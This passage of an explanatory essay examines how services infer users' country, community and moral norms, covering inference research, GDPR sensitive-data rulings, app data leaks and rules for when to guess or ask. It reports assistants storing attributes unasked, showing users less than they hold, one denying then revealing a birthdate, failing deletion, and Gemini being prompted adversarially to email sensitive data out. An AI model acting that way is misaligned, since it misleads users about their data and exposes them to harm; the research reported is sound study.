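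If the service treats the signals as independent, it concludes with 82% probability that she lives in Ukraine and gives Germany 9%. The correct calculation gives Germany 60%, Ukraine 36% and Russia 4%.

The difference comes from a single cell. Only 2% of all users in Germany have Russian menus, but those with Ukrainian numbers are mostly from Ukraine, and many of them speak Russian. The example assumes that 30% of the users with Ukrainian numbers have Russian menus, the same share as in Ukraine. Her number and her menus both result from her origin in a Russian-speaking part of Ukraine, and the simpler calculation counts that origin twice.

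The double counting is worse when her phone roams and its Ukrainian SIM supplies both the number and the address. If S is the number and T is the address, P(T | H, S) is then nearly the same for every country, so the address should hardly change the estimate.

The result also depends on how many users the service has in each country. With 200,000 users in Ukraine instead of 100,000 and the same percentages, the correct calculation would give Ukraine a probability of 53%. The accuracy of a 60% figure therefore depends on how accurate the service's data about its own users is.

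So far the hypotheses have been countries of residence, which are the right ones for a rule of German law. For the border of Crimea, it matters more whether she belongs to a community that regards Crimea as Ukrainian. Suppose 1,400 of the 1,425 matching users in Germany come from Ukraine. They and the 855 who still live there make up 95% of all 2,375 matches. If nearly all of them would choose Ukraine's version of the map, the service can be much surer of how to label Crimea for her than of which country she lives in.

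Moral defaults need one more step, because members of a community disagree. The probability that a user accepts a norm is the sum, over all communities, of the chance that she belongs to each one multiplied by the share of its members who accept the norm:

P(norm | signals) = Σ P(norm | community) × P(community | signals)

The formula assumes that once the community is known, the signals add no information about the norm. Suppose 55% of users from Ukraine and 40% of the others think a widowed mother should move in with her daughter. The chance that the woman in Berlin thinks so is then 0.95 × 55% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 54%. Certainty that she came from Ukraine would raise the figure only to 55%.

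## What privacy is lost when the guess becomes more accurate?

To guess much more accurately how the woman in Berlin sees family duty, a service would have to learn details about her as an individual, such as where she spends her Sunday mornings or what she has told friends about her mother. Five sources could supply such details.

| Source | What it adds to a country guess | How it can mislead |
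|---|---|---|
| Precise location over months | Home, workplace and regular visits, such as to a church or a clinic | A cleaner may visit a mosque as often as a worshipper |
| Names | Likely ethnicity, religion and sex | People may keep a name after leaving a faith |
| Contacts | The diaspora, congregation or profession of the user's friends | Friends often disagree, and they never consented to the analysis |
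| Payment records | Donations, memberships and money sent to relatives | Someone may be paying on a parent's behalf |
| Conversations and stored memories | What the user says about her own beliefs and family | She may be asking for a friend |

Guessing a user's country only narrows them down to one of millions of people, while several of these sources can point to a single household. Conversations are also the only source in which people regularly say which norms they accept, so they are the most useful source for an adviser and probably the riskiest to store.

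### What ordinary text reveals

People often reveal where they live or come from without meaning to. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes, including location, place of birth and income. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and its first three guesses included the right answer about 95% of the time. Their best-known example is a commuter who complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers make in central Melbourne.

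People who had read the same profiles provided the reference answers, and the test counted only attributes they felt fairly sure about. It therefore showed that a model could match careful human readers at a fraction of the cost, but not that it could place 85% of everyone who writes online.

The attack needs little more than a prompt. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reproduces a prompt, adapted from Staab's, that has the model play a guessing game, reason through an author's comments and give its top three guesses.

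*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) discusses an example from a public dataset in which the writer complains about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, a mall that was crowded before Maghrib (the sunset prayer), and paying 28 for snacks and karak, a spiced milk tea. The paper treats the Industrial Area, the price and the karak as strong indicators of Qatar. A model might also infer from "Maghrib" that the writer is Muslim, but that guess would be much weaker, because most people in Qatar are foreigners and anyone who shops there may notice when the malls fill up.

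Some newer work distinguishes an emigrant's origin from their current residence, which phone numbers and IP addresses confuse. *GraphProfiler* (2026) prompts a model to give a user's birthplace or origin "separately from current residence" and to answer "Unknown" rather than guess from stereotypes. A service that did this well would be less likely to mistake the woman in Berlin for a resident of Ukraine, but it would also hold a fact about her past that she may never have chosen to share.

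Names can also reveal a person's race. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) used voter files from Florida and North Carolina, where voters state their own race. Language models were right for up to 84.7% of voters, while the usual method, which combines a surname with the make-up of the person's neighbourhood, was right for 68.2%. Adding details such as party registration raised the models' accuracy to 86.7%. These results are for balanced samples, so accuracy could differ for a service whose users mostly belong to one group.

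There is less evidence on inferring religion and politics, although these matter most for norms. Staab's eight attributes included neither. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that even fairly simple models can infer sensitive traits from Reddit comments, and it suggests that large models may contain information about users even when their outputs deny it.

Tools that delete names and cities from a message target explicit clues. *Beyond PII* (2025) finds that they are not very effective against implicit ones, such as a landmark that gives away the city.

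### What assistants keep

Memory lets an assistant combine clues from many conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied data that 80 ChatGPT users had requested under European law and donated. ChatGPT had created 96% of the 2,050 memory entries in the data without a request that the researchers could detect from words such as "remember" or "save".

About 28% of the entries contained personal data, and 7% contained special-category data, the legal term for data on traits such as health, religion and ethnicity. About 54% of participants had at least one special-category entry, most often about health. OpenAI says in its documentation that it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asks.

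The 7% is uncertain because GPT-4o did the labelling, and on a sample of 100 entries it agreed with the human annotators only 74% of the time on average. When a category is this rare, even a modest rate of false labels can account for much of the total.

A model acting as judge rated 77% of the entries as stated or paraphrased from what users had told ChatGPT, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user had asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. The larger risk is therefore that a remark someone makes to get help with one letter is stored for years.

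In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) ran a controlled test of five assistants in June and July 2026. They invented two people with 83 attributes each, choosing unusual details that an assistant could hardly guess. They had these people mention the attributes in ordinary requests, then checked what each assistant had kept. Even when not asked to remember anything, Claude stored 31% of the attributes, Gemini 34%, Copilot 40% and ChatGPT 81%. ChatGPT stored three-quarters of the attributes about location.

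On average, the memory page that users can open showed about 20% less than the assistants had stored. Copilot once replied that it had no date of birth for the invented user, then disclosed it when the request was reworded. All five assistants also revealed some attributes after Jarin and colleagues had deleted the chats and memories and waited 48 hours. The study used only two invented people on free accounts, so the percentages could change with other profiles. The deletion failures are harder to dismiss, because even one breaks the promise to delete a user's data.

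The assistants stored more when the researchers pasted in an email or document containing words such as "remember". The share Copilot stored rose from 40% to 65%, and ChatGPT began storing sexual preferences and political orientation. Someone who only wants a summary of an old email could add to their profile this way.

### When the community is a protected category

A guess that someone lives in Germany is ordinary personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, because residence, nationality and language are not among the categories that Article 9 protects more strictly. Article 9 prohibits companies from processing data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, and data concerning health, sex life or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies.

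Normative communities are often religions, ethnic groups or political movements, so the labels most informative about a user's norms tend to be the ones Article 9 restricts. This makes it difficult for a service to use more than the user's country. Knowing that a user is Baptist may help an adviser more than knowing that the user lives in Berlin, but the service needs an exception before it can record the user's religion.

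Avoiding the word "Baptist" may not help, because the article also covers data from which someone could deduce a protected trait. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, including details of their spouse or partner, and planned to put much of this online. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but it can show that a man lives with a man. The EU Court of Justice held in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), case C-184/20, that publishing such names was processing special-category data. It reasoned that excluding indirect disclosure would undermine the protection. The ruling came after Brexit, as Panopticon's *Lawful processing conditions and special category data in the CJEU* (2022) notes, so it doesn't bind British courts.

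The Court has since extended this reasoning. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was seeking it. A false guess that a user is Muslim can therefore break the rule. In October 2024, in a dispute between two German pharmacists, the Court held that orders for non-prescription medicines on Amazon are health data. "A certain degree of probability" that the medicine was for the buyer was enough, even though the buyer might be ordering for someone else, according to *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law*.

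A strict reading of these rulings might cover some of the ordinary signals. A phone set to Tibetan or Kurdish is good evidence of its owner's ethnic origin. The Court does not appear to have decided whether a language setting is special-category data, and it might distinguish between using the setting to display menus and using it to sort people by ethnicity.

Critics consider the Court's approach too broad. *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law* warns that it may deter companies too much. CIPL's *Simplification that Delivers* (2026), from an industry-funded think tank, proposes that the stricter rules depend on how a company uses the data, what it intends and what harm could follow. Under that test, a Kurdish menu setting would probably remain ordinary data. But if an assistant saved a note about a user's faith and never used it, that note might also count as ordinary data, even though a leak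 of it could do just as much harm.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the law through a package called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have limited Article 9 of the GDPR largely to data that reveal a trait directly, but the Commission dropped that change from its final proposal. Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, reports that the head of Europe's data protection authorities was "quite relieved". The package still includes an exception that would let sensitive data stay in AI systems where removing it would take disproportionate effort. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the exception would weaken protection for both stated and inferred traits.

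EU governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. It would let companies use sensitive data to train AI models, with safeguards (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*), and only then can the two sides negotiate. Until they agree, Article 9 and the Court's broad reading of it still apply.

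Article 9 limits which traits a company may record, but it does not require the company to have good grounds for attributing them to someone. In 2019 the Oxford scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a "right to reasonable inferences" to fill this gap. It would apply to inferences that invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify, and affect important decisions. The company would have to explain in advance why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and how reliable the method is. People could then challenge inferences they considered unreasonable.

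Such a right would work well for Germany's dialect test, whose developers would have to show how it performs on speakers from border regions. It would help less against a guess that is accurate but unwelcome. A company with an excellent method for detecting users' religion would easily meet the reliability requirement, and having to prove reliability might even encourage it to collect more data. Users' protection would then depend on what counts as "acceptable", which the proposal largely leaves to lawmakers and regulators.

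### How the group shrinks

One way to measure the loss is to count how many people fit what a service knows. Each halving of that group is worth one bit of information:

bits gained = log₂(people who fitted before ÷ people who fit now)

Singling out one person among the world's 8.2 billion takes about 33 bits of information. The table applies this measure to the woman in Berlin, assuming she is a Baptist. The first three group sizes are rounded populations, and the last two are invented.

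| What the service knows | People who fit | Bits gained | Bits still needed to single her out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8,200,000,000 | – | 32.9 |
| Lives in Germany | 83,500,000 | 6.6 | 26.3 |
| Lives in Berlin | 3,700,000 | 4.5 | 21.8 |
| Speaks Russian | 200,000 | 4.2 | 17.6 |
| Is a Baptist | 2,000 | 6.6 | 11.0 |

Her faith narrows the group about as much as her country did. If half of the 2,000 are women and their ages are spread evenly over 64 years, knowing her sex and year of birth would add 7 bits of information and leave about 16 people. Her postcode would then probably identify her.

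Each figure depends on what the service already knows. A time zone that matches Berlin's adds nothing once the service knows she lives there. But a record of movements can narrow the group very quickly. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied 1.5 million mobile phone users and found that four readings of time and place, accurate to the hour and the nearest phone mast, were enough to single out 95% of them. Together, those four readings provide roughly 20 bits of information.

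In return, the service gets a somewhat better guess about her norms. The earlier calculation gave about a 54% chance that she thinks a widowed mother should move in with her daughter. Suppose the figure among Berlin's Russian-speaking Baptists is 70%. A service that assumed this view would then be wrong about 30% of them instead of 46%, but it would have to attach a religious label to all 2,000.

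Bits are a good measure of the risk from a record without a name, such as one that a data broker sells. They are less relevant when a user has an account under her own name, because the company already knows who she is. The harm then is that the company now holds a fact about her religion, which it could leak, sell or have to give to a court.

### Data from a prayer app and a dating app

In November 2020, the news site Motherboard reported that Muslim Pro, a prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, was sending users' locations to a data broker called X-Mode. The broker's customers included US military contractors. Muslim Pro denied selling data to the military and ended its relationship with X-Mode. Motherboard did not establish what the military did with information about the app's users.

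The app needed a location to calculate prayer times and the direction of Mecca, but not a precise one. Moving 10 km changes the time of the sunset prayer by less than a minute in most places, so a location rounded to the nearest town would have worked almost as well. Precise readings can show where a user lives and which mosque they attend, and the app's name alone suggests their religion. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission barred X-Mode and its successor from selling data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics and places of worship.

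Records without names can still expose individuals. In July 2021 a Catholic newsletter, The Pillar, used commercially available data from Grindr, a dating app for gay, bisexual, trans and queer people. The newsletter matched one phone to the home and office of a senior official at the US bishops' conference, who resigned.

Norway's data protection authority has treated the mere use of Grindr as sensitive. Xandr, an advertising company that Microsoft now owns, received data about Grindr users through the automatic auctions in which advertisers bid for space in the app. The data included at least the fact that someone was using Grindr, an advertising ID and an IP address. In October 2026 the authority fined Xandr €8.6 million, according to the EDPB's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing*. It held that these were data about sexual orientation and that the consent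 Grindr had collected was invalid. Chen (2026) reports in *Norway fined a Microsoft subsidiary $9.6 million* that Xandr had three weeks to appeal.

The IP address, which on its own reveals nothing about sexual orientation, became part of a sensitive record here because the app's name came with it.

Assistants could also leak personal information. Jarin and colleagues gave Gemini access to email and used adversarial prompts to make it send messages to an outside recipient. The messages disclosed the attribute in question 31.9% of the time, though nobody had mentioned it in that conversation. The other four assistants did not send emails on their own in these tests, so the experiment doesn't show how they would behave with the same access.

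### When a wrong guess protects the user

A gay man in Cairo might have told nobody about his orientation. Egyptian police have used dating apps to find and arrest gay men. If his assistant assumes he is straight and gives him advice about finding a wife, the advice may be useless and hurtful, but he can ignore it. If the assistant works out that he is gay and saves that inference, anyone who unlocks his phone or gets into his account may find it. The police could also demand it from the company.

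An accurate label is good for him only if

benefit of better answers > chance of exposure × harm of exposure

Suppose the label improves 50 answers a year, each worth one unit to a user, and an arrest would be as bad for him as losing 100,000 units. A 1 in 2,000 chance each year that a leak leads to his arrest would then cancel the whole benefit. The numbers are invented, but the potential harm is so much larger than the benefit that even a small risk of a leak matters.

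A critic of the government in Minsk has a similar reason to prefer a vague profile. If a service classifies him as an average Belarusian, its defaults may irritate him, but nothing in his record sets him apart. A public guess, like X's country labels, is riskier because the authorities can see it without asking the service.

Misclassification is unreliable protection, however. The company may still have the conversations that could have led it to the right conclusion, and the police can read those themselves. A system that makes mistakes will also label some straight men as gay, which exposes them to the same danger. Both groups would be safer if the service did not infer orientation at all. It could instead give everyone in Egypt who asks about dating apps the same warning about the police.

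### Designs that limit the loss

Apple's iCloud Private Relay sends web traffic through two relays run by different companies. Apple runs the first, which receives the user's IP address but not the name of the website. The second receives the website's name without the user's IP address, and gives the website a temporary one. Users can choose whether the temporary address reflects their general location or only their country and time zone.

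With the broader setting, a website can still apply most national rules, but it can't show local results or reliably apply state laws. Louisiana and Mississippi are in the same time zone, so Bluesky could not have used an address from this setting to decide which users Mississippi's law covered. The relay doesn't help people avoid their own country's rules, because it gives them an address in that country. It also requires a paid subscription, covers mainly browsing in Safari, and is unavailable in some countries, including China.

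Inference on the device protects more privacy, because the service need not receive the guess. A map app could download every version of a contested label, and the phone could select one based on its own settings. This works well when there are only a few options, but it suits legal blocks poorly because a user who can change the phone's settings can get around them. A chatbot that runs on a company's servers still receives every message, and moving it onto the phone usually means using a smaller model. The profile also stays on the phone, which might be the first thing police in Cairo search.

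The company also gives up information it could use to find its mistakes. If it never learns which users are Kurdish, it can't easily check whether it places Kurdish speakers in the wrong country more often than other users. It could recruit volunteers for a test, but they might not resemble the rest of its users.

Another option is to rewrite questions so that they reveal less about the user. Dash and colleagues trained models to turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. More than 94% of the rewritten questions no longer revealed the sensitive fact. The researchers checked that the meaning stayed similar, but not whether the answers were as good. A daughter whose question is rewritten to ask about widowed mothers in general may get advice that ignores what is unusual about her own mother.

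Short retention limits how much a leak or a court order can expose. If Slack had kept login locations for only 30 days, it could not have closed an account over a trip to Cuba years earlier. But that policy would also delete the dated history that distinguishes an emigrant from a traveller. Short retention also protects users only if deletion works, and deletion failed at least in part for all five assistants that Jarin and colleagues tested.

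A service could also save the norm setting and delete the evidence behind it. For the woman in Berlin, it would record only that its map should show Crimea as part of Ukraine, and delete the phone number, language and messages that led to this choice. That would remove most of the detail about her life, but anyone who obtained the record could still infer her probable view of the war. Under the Court's reasoning, even this one setting might therefore be data about her political opinions.

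## When should a system guess, ask or leave the norm alone?

A service does not always need a better guess about its users. It can also ask them, or leave the norm alone, and a short calculation shows which option is best. Let p be the chance that the guess is right, B the benefit to the user of a right adaptation, C the harm of a wrong one and q the cost of having to answer a question. Not adapting counts as zero. Then

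value of guessing = pB − (1 − p)C

value of asking = B − q

and three comparisons follow:

- Guessing beats not adapting when p > C/(B + C).
- Asking beats guessing when (1 − p)(B + C) > q.
- Asking beats not adapting when B > q.

Here p is the chance that the norm setting fits the user, which can be much lower than the chance that the country is right. For an Emirati address, the earlier estimates were about 99% that the country is right and 20% to 31% that the norms fit.

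The rule simplifies one that Horvitz derived at Microsoft in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* for LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment, and two thresholds determined whether it did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar. Most emails call for no appointment, so at low probabilities even a question was a nuisance. But nearly everyone prefers some unit of temperature, so asking about such a norm gets a useful answer however poor the guess was.

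### Units and withheld information

Suppose a service is 90% sure of a user's norms. It could use the guess to choose the units in a recipe, or to withhold information about abortion from a user it thinks would object. The values of B, C and q below are invented.

| Adaptation | B | C | q | Value of guessing | Value of asking | Value of not adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in a recipe | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 1 | 0 |
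| Withholding information about abortion | 2 | 40 | 3 | −2.2 | −1 | 0 |

The service should guess the units, because a user who gets the wrong ones can convert them. With these values, guessing is better than not adapting when p is above 33%, and better than asking when p is above 67%.

The system should not withhold the information. A woman who needs it may never find out that it was missing, so the guess would have to be more than 95% likely to be right. Even if C were only 20, guessing would do more harm than good. Asking her what she thinks of abortion is intrusive, and here the harm outweighs the benefit of adapting the answer. For a less personal question, such as whether she wants details of clinics, the harm might be only 1, and asking would then be the best option.

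Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, also chose units as "relatively safe" to adapt, because countries standardize them. They gave models 3,672 conversations containing cues such as the name of a French shop. The best model in each family named the right country about 80% of the time after one cue and almost always after two. But the models used the local unit much less often than they named the right country. Telling them to work out the user's background before answering largely closed this gap in the stronger models. A service therefore can't take p from a test of how well a model guesses countries, even for units.

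The researchers also left the United Kingdom out of the questions about distance and room size because people there mix metric and imperial units. Knowing that a user is in the UK therefore isn't enough to choose the right unit for those questions.

### Which question is worth asking?

A question is useful only if the answer could change what the service does. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states formally that asking cannot be worthwhile if no answer would change the system's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its options. If a map service would show Crimea as Ukrainian to the woman in Berlin whether she lived in Germany or Ukraine, it has no reason to ask her where she lives.

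*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a procedure for language models. The model estimates how likely each possible user intent is, simulates answers to a question, and calculates how much, on average, knowing the answer would improve its best action. It asks only if that gain outweighs the burden of asking.

The case of the widowed mother's care shows that some questions are much more useful than others. Suppose that assuming the daughter's actual view benefits her by one unit and assuming the opposite harms her by one. The earlier estimate gave a 54% chance that she thinks her mother should move in, so acting on it has an expected benefit of only about 0.08 units. Asking whether she comes from Ukraine would add 0.02 units, because the answer would barely change the estimate. Asking what she and her mother want would add about 0.92 units, less the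 effort of answering, and the service wouldn't need to learn where she comes from.

Dong and colleagues tested their procedure with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. The procedure matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the researchers chose the penalty for asking a question, so the tests don't show how much questions annoy real users. The procedure also relies on the model's own probabilities. These may be inaccurate for social norms, since Eriksson and colleagues found that models are bad at telling which societies are stricter.

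*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) studies agents that ask for missing details after a tool call fails. When a flight booking fails, for example, the agent can tell that it lacks something. An assistant that gives bad advice about a mother's care gets no error message, so it would have to recognize its assumption before it could ask about it.

### False answers, fear and legal duties

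The rule assumes that people answer truthfully. If only a share h of them do, the value of asking falls to hB − (1 − h)C − q, and asking beats guessing only when (h − p)(B + C) > q. In the abortion example with the smaller q, asking beats leaving the norm alone only if more than 97.6% of people answer truthfully.

Averaging the harm of asking across all users can hide the people for whom a question is dangerous. If an assistant asked everyone in Egypt about their sexual orientation, most users might only be irritated, but a gay man could reasonably fear that his answer would reach the police. Refusing might look like an admission, and lying would get him the wrong advice. The service should base q on the risk to him or not ask. Special-category law may also require his explicit consent before the service records his answer.

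Sometimes the law requires a service to adapt, so the service has to guess or ask. If it asks, the law may not accept the user's word. Mississippi, for example, required Bluesky to verify ages, so having users tick a box would not have been enough.

Legal penalties also make a company's values of B and C differ from its users'. Suppose a service risks a $10,000 fine for each user it fails to block and loses $10 for each user it blocks by mistake. It saves money by blocking anyone with more than a 0.1% chance of being in the state, even if 999 of every 1,000 people it blocks are elsewhere. A regulator who wants fewer wrongful blocks could protect companies that use a reasonable method from fines, or require companies to offer a quick appeal.

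Counting "not adapting" as zero is also only a convention, since an assistant that doesn't adapt a recipe to the user still has to give the oven temperature in some unit. Eriksson and colleagues' results suggest that an assistant that merely ignores a user's country may apply its own idea of American norms. To leave a moral norm alone, an assistant has to avoid assuming an answer to the moral question.

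### Two European procedures for locating a customer

European law sets a minimum amount of evidence for establishing a customer's country in its tax rules and a maximum in its rules on streaming abroad.

Companies that sell apps, e-books or streaming to consumers generally owe value-added tax in the customer's country. The European Union (2025) presumes that a customer lives in the country indicated by two items of "non-contradictory evidence" (consolidated text of 14 April 2025). These can include a billing address, an IP address, bank details, a SIM card's country code, a landline's location or other commercially relevant information.

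The law presumes that a customer lives where her landline is if she receives the service over it, and in her SIM's country if she receives the service over a mobile network. The seller can rebut either presumption with three items of evidence that agree. The woman in Berlin could therefore count as a resident of Germany when she buys an e-book at home and as a resident of Ukraine when she buys one on the tram, unless the seller has three items of evidence that place her in Germany.

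A firm needs only one item, from a third party such as a payment company, if its sales under the two-item rule don't exceed €100,000 in the current or the previous year. The European Union introduced this exception for small firms after finding that two items were "extremely burdensome" to obtain in certain circumstances.

One weakness of the VAT rule is that it lists an IP address and a SIM code as separate items, even if one roaming Ukrainian SIM produced both. A service that wants two signals should instead choose ones with different causes, such as a bank account and a home internet connection. The law's treatment of time is a better model, because only the circumstances at the time of the sale count. An old holiday in Crimea could not affect the tax on an e-book today, though in 2018 it could lead Slack to close an account.

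The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1128*, known as the Portability Regulation, lets people who pay for a streaming service in one EU country keep using it during a temporary stay in another. The provider must verify where the subscriber lives, using no more than two of 11 listed means, which include identity documents, payment details, utility bills, tax records and phone contracts. A user's own declaration, an IP check and, usually, a postal address count only when combined with one of the stronger means.

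A provider that later has reasonable doubts may check the IP address alone, but it may record the result only in "binary format" (in practice, whether the subscriber is in the country of residence). It may use verification data only for the check and must destroy them once the check is complete. An AI company could adopt all these limits when guessing a user's country.

The European Commission's *Report on the application of Regulation (EU) 2017/1128* (2022) suggests that the limit of two verification methods is workable. Of the providers surveyed, 62% used IP checks and 54% used payment details, often together, and most were satisfied with the methods available. But two consumer organizations had received complaints about services that used more than two methods or demanded documents such as rental contracts. At least ten providers limited how long subscribers could use the service abroad,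 or planned to, although the regulation doesn't allow a fixed limit.

A maximum of two pieces of evidence limits what a provider can collect, but it doesn't guarantee that the evidence is accurate or that everyone can supply it. A refugee in a shelter may have no bank account, utility bill or phone contract in her name. If the provider can't verify where she lives, she loses the right to use her subscription abroad.

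### Alternatives to a hidden guess

The simplest alternative is to let the user set a region, as Google does for Search and for Maps on the web. But a single setting can't cover every norm. An American in Istanbul may want temperatures in Fahrenheit, advice on Turkish employment law and reminders about US tax. Separate settings for units, map labels and each area of law would let him have all three. Most people would probably never open them, so the service would still need sensible defaults.

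Letting users declare their own region works better for customs than for laws. If someone in Ohio asks for Japanese etiquette or metric units, nobody else is worse off, and her choice is better evidence of what she wants than her address. With laws, people could choose whichever region gets them around a rule. A teenager in Mississippi could claim to live in Louisiana, and a film fan in France could claim to live in Japan. This is a serious problem because the rule may be meant to stop people who want to break it.

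The reply is weaker when one person chooses for others, such as a father who selects strict religious norms for an account that his adult daughters share. Contested labels can also raise legal issues, since some governments require maps to show their version of a border.

In the Commission's survey, only a third of providers reported abuse or attempts to get around the residence check, and those reported very few cases. But providers can't count the attempts they miss. And because a declaration alone was never enough to pass the check, the survey is weak evidence about services that simply take a user's word.

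A service can also show its guess and let the user correct it. *SpecEval* quotes a rule for AI models along these lines: *SpecEval* (2025) gives the text of a published behaviour specification, under which a trivial question may be better "stated as an assumption that the user can correct". If a share r of the users whom the service misjudges correct it, its effective accuracy rises to

p + (1 − p)r

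With p at 90% and r at 80%, this is 98%, enough to pass the 95% threshold in the abortion example. The improvement depends on users noticing the mistake. A reader sees at once that a recipe is in Fahrenheit but can't tell that a paragraph is missing. This is why OpenAI's promised notices about legal omissions matter. For the student in Toronto whose messages WeChat silently blocked, r was close to zero.

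Chatbots often appear to make unstated assumptions about which country's law applies. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested seven models with 60 short prompts on subjects such as unemployment insurance, in English and in Chinese, without naming a country. When the models were told to give a single answer, 74.5% of answers to English prompts assumed American rules and 53.3% of answers to Chinese prompts assumed China's. Without that instruction, the models more often compared countries or stayed general, but each still leaned the same way. Asking only for direct and concise answers did not make the models settle on one country more often overall, but an operator who demands a single answer could make wrong assumptions about law more frequent.

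Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask for the location or state at the start which country's rules it is assuming. They acknowledge that frequent questions are a burden, especially for newcomers who don't yet know the local terms. The study doesn't show how often models already ask which country the user means, because its prompts were bare phrases rather than real requests and its labels had no separate category for answers that asked.

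A third alternative is to present several norms, as Google does with its double label for the Gulf. In an experiment reported in *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 125 participants chose replies to questions such as what drinks a bar had. When they couldn't tell which kind of drink the customer wanted, they were more likely to list everything if there were four options and more likely to ask if there were eight. An assistant could similarly describe two or three common views of what children owe a widowed parent, but it should not describe the tax law of thirty countries.

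### When is it acceptable to adapt to an implicit cue?

Even a helpful adaptation can be objectionable if the user never learns what triggered it. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) studies cases where a model infers a user's background from how a question is phrased and tailors its answer. If someone asks what "color" a football is, the American spelling suggests the answer is brown, while "colour" suggests black and white.

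Jin and colleagues propose three tests, each based on a school of moral philosophy. A developer would check whether the adaptation does more good than harm, and who benefits or is harmed; whether using the inferred trait breaks a law, such as one on privacy or discrimination; and whether people would accept the practice after public discussion, with users informed and asked for consent. Choosing units of measurement based on a user's spelling easily passes all three tests, while withholding information about abortion because a user seems religious probably fails them all.

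The researchers' own examples show how hard it is to classify cases. They treat cultural adaptation as good for the user, but half the questions in that experiment are matters of opinion, including whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. A system can fairly use British spelling to decide which sport "football" means, but the spelling is a poor reason to give a different view of alcohol. The researchers also note that people may use British English while living in an American culture.

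They consider it unethical for a model to write worse essays for people who use African-American English or make mistakes typical of second-language speakers. They report such a difference only for Alpaca, a small early model. But by their stated significance threshold, their table shows differences between kinds of English for six of the seven models, though the disadvantaged group varies. This matters for emigrants and refugees, many of whom write to assistants in a language they are still learning.

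Removing all implicit adaptation would also remove some that is useful. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how to suppress the internal patterns behind this adaptation, and warns that suppressing the pattern for age could remove suitable recommendations for children along with the stereotypes.

### How to audit a service

An outside auditor can test how a service uses a signal by creating matched accounts that differ only in that signal. Citizen Lab did this for WeChat with phone numbers and networks, and Jin and colleagues did it for language models with pairs of prompts. An audit of a chatbot could start from one profile and change the IP address, phone number, interface language, writing language and stated country one at a time. Two alternatives for each signal would give 11 profiles, including the original. Asking each of 50 questions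 ten times per profile would take 5,500 conversations.

The repetitions show how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. Without them, an auditor could mistake random variation for an effect of the phone number. Some profiles should also combine conflicting signals, such as a German address, a Ukrainian number and Russian menus, because changing one signal at a time can't show which one prevails.

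People who label the answers should not know which profile produced them. Wang and Suresh hid the models' names from their annotator, and a second annotator relabelled 150 answers and agreed with the first on 83%. But both annotators could see whether a prompt was in English or Chinese. An auditor could translate all the answers into one language first, but this might lose nuances of tone.

Test accounts show an auditor what a service changes. To learn whether the changes suit users, the auditor needs volunteers who say where they live, which laws apply to them and which norm they would have chosen in each case. The auditor should report how often the service got the country wrong and, among people whose country it got right, how often it chose the wrong norm. For legal blocks, the auditor should also count people the service wrongly blocked separately from people it should have blocked but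 didn't.

An auditor should report each rate separately for emigrants, refugees, VPN users and speakers of minority languages. If these groups make up 5% of users, and a service is right for 60% of them and 99% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is still 97%. A random sample of about 250 volunteers per group would be enough to measure an error rate of 20% to within five percentage points. Refugees who volunteer are unlikely to be a random sample because some refugees fear being identified, so the auditor might have to recruit them through organizations they trust and keep their names from the company being tested.
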